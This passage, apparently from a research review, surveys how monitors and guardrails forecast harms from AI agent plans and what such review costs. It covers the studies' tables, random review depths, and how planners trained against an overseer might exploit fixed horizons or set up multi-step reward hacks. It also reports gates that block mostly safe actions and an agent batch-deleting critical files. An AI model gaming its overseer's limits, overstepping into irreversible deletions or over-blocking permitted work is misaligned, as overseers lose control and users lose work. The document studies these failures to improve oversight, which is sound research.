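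Because most actions are safe, a predictor's accuracy can stay high while its recall falls. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that never gives a warning is right 95 per cent of the time. A predictor that flags 10 of the risky actions and 10 of the safe ones is also right 95 per cent of the time, although it misses four-fifths of the risky actions. An overseer would usually prefer a third predictor that flags 40 risky actions and 90 safe ones, even though it is right only 90 per cent of the time.

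The test is harder than reviewing a written plan because the predictor had to forecast the agent's next actions, which a plan would have listed, and get their timing exactly right. If it predicted a leak at the fourth action and the leak came at the third, it was wrong about both actions, even though an overseer could have acted on the warning. But six actions is a short run, and a forecast that weakens within it is not an encouraging basis for judging what a script will do next month.

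Training seems to help monitors predict failure. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor trained on the outcomes of past runs to warn when an agent is about to fail its task. The monitor did better than every comparison method in all 24 settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no such training, scored 0.45, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.11 out of 1 on the four benchmarks. A longer warning horizon gave the trained monitor more notice but did not always raise its recall.

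*PrefixGuard* predicts failed tasks, which are much easier to collect and label than delayed harms. Two other papers address safety more directly. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) estimates how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe, and anticipated 88.3 per cent of violations. *JANUS* (2026) trains a guardrail to anticipate delayed risks from part of a run. With the guardrail, attacks on the agent succeeded less often on four benchmarks, and the agent could still do its ordinary work. Some of the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore come from using general models without special training. None of these results shows how accurate a forecast is when the harm comes long after the task ends.

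A better test would keep the plan the same and vary only the delay before the harm. Researchers could write pairs of plans for a simulated company, one harmless and the other with a harm that arrives after 1, 5, 20 or 100 steps, and run both to the end. The overseer would read each plan and say whether it leads to harm at any point. If it caught most of the harms at 100 steps without rejecting many harmless plans, deep review would be worth considering. If it rejected harmful and harmless plans equally often once the delay reached 20 steps, looking further ahead would be guesswork.

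### Whether the forecast does the work

A guardrail that forecasts poorly can still make an agent safer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a gate modelled on Chen and colleagues' SafePred. They altered the gate's feedback and measured the effect on HarnessAudit. The table gives the results for an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
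|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action tried in a sandbox first | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was safest when the forecasts were reversed. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, reversing the forecast gave a perfect safety score and a completion score of 4.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't have to come from using a valid forecast. The completion scores suggest that the agent was safer because it did less. A reversed forecast blocks safe actions, which are most of what the agent proposes, so the agent has few chances to break a rule.

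The test with unrelated text is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation but kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky. The gate could still have blocked the right actions. The result suggests that this agent didn't need the explanation to stay safe, though it completed fewer tasks without it. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

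The sandbox result is more directly relevant to review depth. The gate ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual outcome instead of a forecast. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, this was no safer than using the normal forecast. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Such a sandbox gives reliable evidence about one action, but it does not reveal a harm that needs a second action.

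One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still described the strip as live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

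The predictor had found the hazard and then accepted it on the second request, so greater depth would not have helped, but the register of harms described earlier might have. Any evaluation of a deeper review should therefore include a control that blocks the same number of actions at random. If the random control does as well, slowing the agent is enough and the forecasts are unnecessary.

### Whether an overseer can recognise a quiet plan

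The case for looking further ahead when a plan is unsettled depends on being able to tell settled plans from unsettled ones. Nobody seems to have tested this ability directly, but several studies have tested parts of it, and their results are not very reassuring.

*PASTABench* (2026) comes closest to deciding between these views. It contains 1,139 runs by AI agents, each marked at the first visible sign of risk and at the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. In one example, the first sign is a warning that some files are critical, and the later turn is a command to delete them in a batch without confirmation. A monitor has to stop the agent between the two, early enough to prevent the harm but not so early that it disrupts ordinary work.

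*PASTABench* tests whether a monitor can recognise approaching danger. A quiet test must also detect when danger has passed, so that the overseer can stop looking. An overseer could do well on *PASTABench* but declare a plan finished while a temporary account was still open.

An overseer also has to judge how serious and how reversible a single action is. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), language models judged whether people could reverse actions in mobile apps, and were right between 47 and 67 per cent of the time. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which trained annotators labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions included sending an email and deleting an account. Leading models at the time labelled less than 60 per cent of actions correctly and caught less than 60 per cent of the high-risk ones.

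When Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on these labels, its accuracy rose from 37 to 80 per cent and its recall of high-risk actions from 20 to 76 per cent. Both studies used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current ones may well do better. But part of the difficulty lies in the task itself, since the annotators could not always tell what a button would do and sometimes had to press it before labelling it.

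Tool descriptions don't settle the matter either. Many tools for AI agents come with short hints, such as whether the tool only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own reversibility classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118. An overseer that followed the hints would have allowed an action that needed approval under the labels for 20 tools, and asked for approval that wasn't needed under the labels for 41. The draft labels also contain errors, so these figures count disagreements, not mistakes in the hints or the labels.

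The same action can also be reversible in one situation and not in another. In their draft labels, Waghmare and Sufi marked saving a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as something an agent could undo exactly. When they tried it during an unfinished merge of two versions, the documented way to undo the commit did not restore the state of the merge. A fixed list of triggers would miss this, because reversibility depends on what else is in progress.

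Where the overseer looks also matters. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared ways of finding harm after a run had ended. In two simulated environments, a judge that read only the record of the run found 53 per cent of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a second judge, which inspected the files and accounts the agent had left behind, raised this to 94 per cent. On a third set of tasks the gain was smaller, from 67 to 77 per cent. Although these judges looked for harm already done, a quiet test would probably also need to inspect the state of the computer, because the plan may not mention whether an account is still open.

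There is also some evidence that the importance of a step becomes clear only later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an automated judge ranked the 2,849 actions in 167 runs by how much each contributed to the goal. The actions moved an average of 1.95 places when the judge could also see each action's immediate result, and 3.30 places when it could see the whole run. In a task that involved heating a mug, opening the microwave got a low score until the judge could see the mug being heated. The rankings concern progress, not harm, but an overseer choosing which steps to examine closely would have the same difficulty with a step like the backup in the database migration.

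A simulation could test the ability directly:

1. Stop a plan at some point and ask the overseer whether anything is still pending.
2. Let the simulated world run for a year without the agent.
3. Compare it with a copy in which the plan never started.

If the plan keeps causing new changes after the stopping point, the state was unsettled. The simulation would need to include customers, colleagues and attackers, because insecure code causes no harm until someone exploits it. The most important measurement would be how often the overseer judged an unsettled state to be quiet, because it would then stop searching.

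If overseers were good at recognizing when a plan has settled, extending reviews selectively would look much better than giving every plan the same depth. If they were bad at it, a terminal condition based on a few states that people had checked in advance would be safer, although it would rule out more plans. This skill matters less for MONA, whose overseer approves steps without having to identify when a plan has settled, but still has to notice when a step leaves something dangerous pending.

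### What review costs

Token use is the easiest overhead to measure. The table shows what Zhao and colleagues' gate achieved while multiplying token use by 6.3 on HarnessAudit and by 3.2 on household tasks. The last two columns give the percentage of household runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Agent's model | HarnessAudit safety, no gate | With gate | HarnessAudit completion, no gate | With gate | Safe household success, no gate | With gate |
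|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

On HarnessAudit, the gate improved safety by 3 to 10 points for all four models. Completion fell noticeably for two and hardly changed for the others. In the household tasks, safe success rose substantially for Gemini-3.7-Flash, fell for GLM-5.3-Flash and changed little for the other two. Making the forecast optional used fewer tokens, but on HarnessAudit agents asked for one in at most 47 per cent of runs, and safety adherence fell for two models and rose for two.

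Even a review that doesn't look ahead can add substantial overhead. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In the strictest version, a planner chose a strategy, an actor proposed an action, and a verifier checked the action against the company's rules before it went ahead. The same model played all three parts. The actor could revise a rejected action, but the third proposal in a turn went ahead even if the verifier rejected it.

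A run counted as a safe success only if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The token figures compare the strictest version with an agent that had no verifier.

| Model and task | Success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
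| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but it at least doubled the computation and produced almost no safe successes. The 94 per cent rate comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where almost every successful run still broke a rule. The most likely explanation is that the verifier failed to recognise violations that the later audit counted. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved made-up customer or order numbers, and Sah and colleagues say that a verifier reading only text has trouble checking where a number came from.

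Sah and colleagues put more weight on a second problem, that agents rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection. By their count, recovery ranged from 21 per cent in simpler tasks to almost nothing in the shop, although one of the shop figures rests on only three rejections. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit in the shop from 15 to 30 turns increased success only from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain. They acknowledge that larger models may recover better.

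If agents recover badly from false alarms, each one is likely to prevent a task from being finished. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that longer review windows led to more rejections but did not improve discrimination. An overseer that extends its reviews may therefore reject more good plans without getting better at identifying bad ones.

Lost work can easily cost more than tokens. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, one task in 1,000 would otherwise end in serious harm, and the gate prevents half of those harms. On HarnessAudit the gate adds about 716,000 tokens per task, or 72 cents, so it pays for itself if a serious harm costs more than about $1,430. If the gate also makes the agent fail 8.4 more tasks in every 100, the drop in GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score, and each failure costs $10, the threshold rises to about $3,120. (The prices and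 the rate of harm are invented.)

On these assumptions, a full forecast is easy to justify before an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, but hard to justify for every action in low-stakes work, where late feedback is easier to defend. The effort of forecasting is therefore a reason to match review to the consequences of each step, provided the overseer can recognise those consequences. MONA moves much of this effort into training, because a planner that has learned not to set up later rewards does not need a forecast at every step to stop it from doing so.

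Restricting review to a few kinds of action, as Kang and colleagues' POLAR does, does not eliminate lost work. Within each type of task, the better an agent scored without the review gate, the less its score rose or the more it fell with the gate. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the change in score is calculated from the ungated score, and the data cover only six models. But the pattern suggests that results from weak agents may make a gate look better than it would be for strong ones.

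These drawbacks could also shrink. A small predictor like the one Lin and colleagues built eliminates most of the extra token use, but it doesn't solve the problem of blocking good actions. *From Refusal to Recovery* describes a guardrail that replaces a risky action with a safe one instead of only flagging it. In simulated driving and online shopping, it avoided disasters such as collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance. Both settings have a clear measure of disaster, which makes a safe replacement easier to find than in open-ended office work.

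A fair comparison of the approaches would give the same agents the same tasks and the same review budget. One overseer would spread the budget evenly across every action, another would spend it only at triggers, and a third would spend it on checking a terminal condition. Researchers would then compare how many harms each overseer prevented for every good task it stopped. Zhao and colleagues and Sah and colleagues provide parts of this comparison for one type of gate at a time.

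### What happens when planners adapt

A review that stops by a fixed rule creates a new horizon, because some harms fall outside the rule. A review with a fixed depth of 6, for example, misses harms that first appear at step 7 or later. Choosing the depth at random seems to solve this problem, since no planner could know the limit in advance.

Suppose the overseer picks each review's depth at random from 3 to 10 steps, with all eight depths equally likely. The overseer sees a harm at step 6 if the depth is at least 6, which is a 5 in 8 chance. The chance falls to 1 in 8 at step 10 and to zero at step 11 or later. Random depths therefore blur the horizon between steps 3 and 10 but don't remove it.

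The random depth averages 6.5 steps, so this overseer does slightly more work than one that always looks 6 steps ahead. It sees a harm at step 7 in half its reviews, while the fixed review never does. But in 3 of 8 reviews it misses a harm at step 6 that the fixed review would always see. Random depth is therefore a reasonable precaution if harms tend to cluster just past a known limit, but if they occur by chance, it mostly changes which harms the overseer misses.

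An overseer could remove the maximum search depth by continuing after each step with a probability of 0.85. The average depth would be about 6.7 steps. The search would reach step 11 in about 20 per cent of reviews, but step 50 in only about 1 in 2,900. The search would no longer have a definite horizon, but distant harms would count for so little that the result would be much like discounting them.

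A quiet test and a terminal condition don't count steps, so neither has a fixed depth for a harm to fall beyond. But a quiet test can miss harms that leave nothing pending, and a terminal condition can fail when the overseer wrongly counts a state as safe. MONA reduces the agent's incentive to exploit all these limits, though it still depends on the overseer's approval of each step.

If planners adapt strongly, fixed and random depths become much less appealing, and terminal conditions and MONA more so. If planners hardly adapt, the simplest deeper review that catches ordinary mistakes may be good enough.

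Most of the evidence cannot distinguish these cases, because it comes from planners that did not learn from being reviewed. Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts on recorded runs and the gate on fixed models. An agent could revise a rejected action, but nothing it learned carried over to the next task. Sah and colleagues used fixed models, as did Kang and colleagues. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs, and Zheng and colleagues used a fixed set of labelled actions. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent is not malicious, and the agents in Canale and Soulis's back office made honest mistakes. Han and colleagues describe their measurement as non-adaptive.

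The detection rates in these studies are therefore best read as rates for harms that arise by chance. They may be roughly right for an agent whose developers never train it on the overseer's verdicts and never pick the best-scoring of many drafts. For other agents they are probably too high, and nobody knows by how much. The main exception is the work on MONA, in which Farquhar and colleagues trained planners on an overseer's feedback. Multi-step hacks appeared under ordinary training, but the study compared two training methods, not different rules for ending a review.

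Researchers could test this by training copies of one planner in a closed simulation, each under a different oversight rule: a fixed depth, a random depth, a quiet test or a terminal condition. They would also audit the approved plans to a much greater depth, and would need to keep the findings out of training and out of the choice between drafts so that the planner never learns from them. If the share of approved plans with harm that only the audit detects stayed level as training continued, the figures from fixed planners would be a fair guide to planners that learn. If that share rose under one rule but not another, that would show the second rule holds up better when the planner learns from it.
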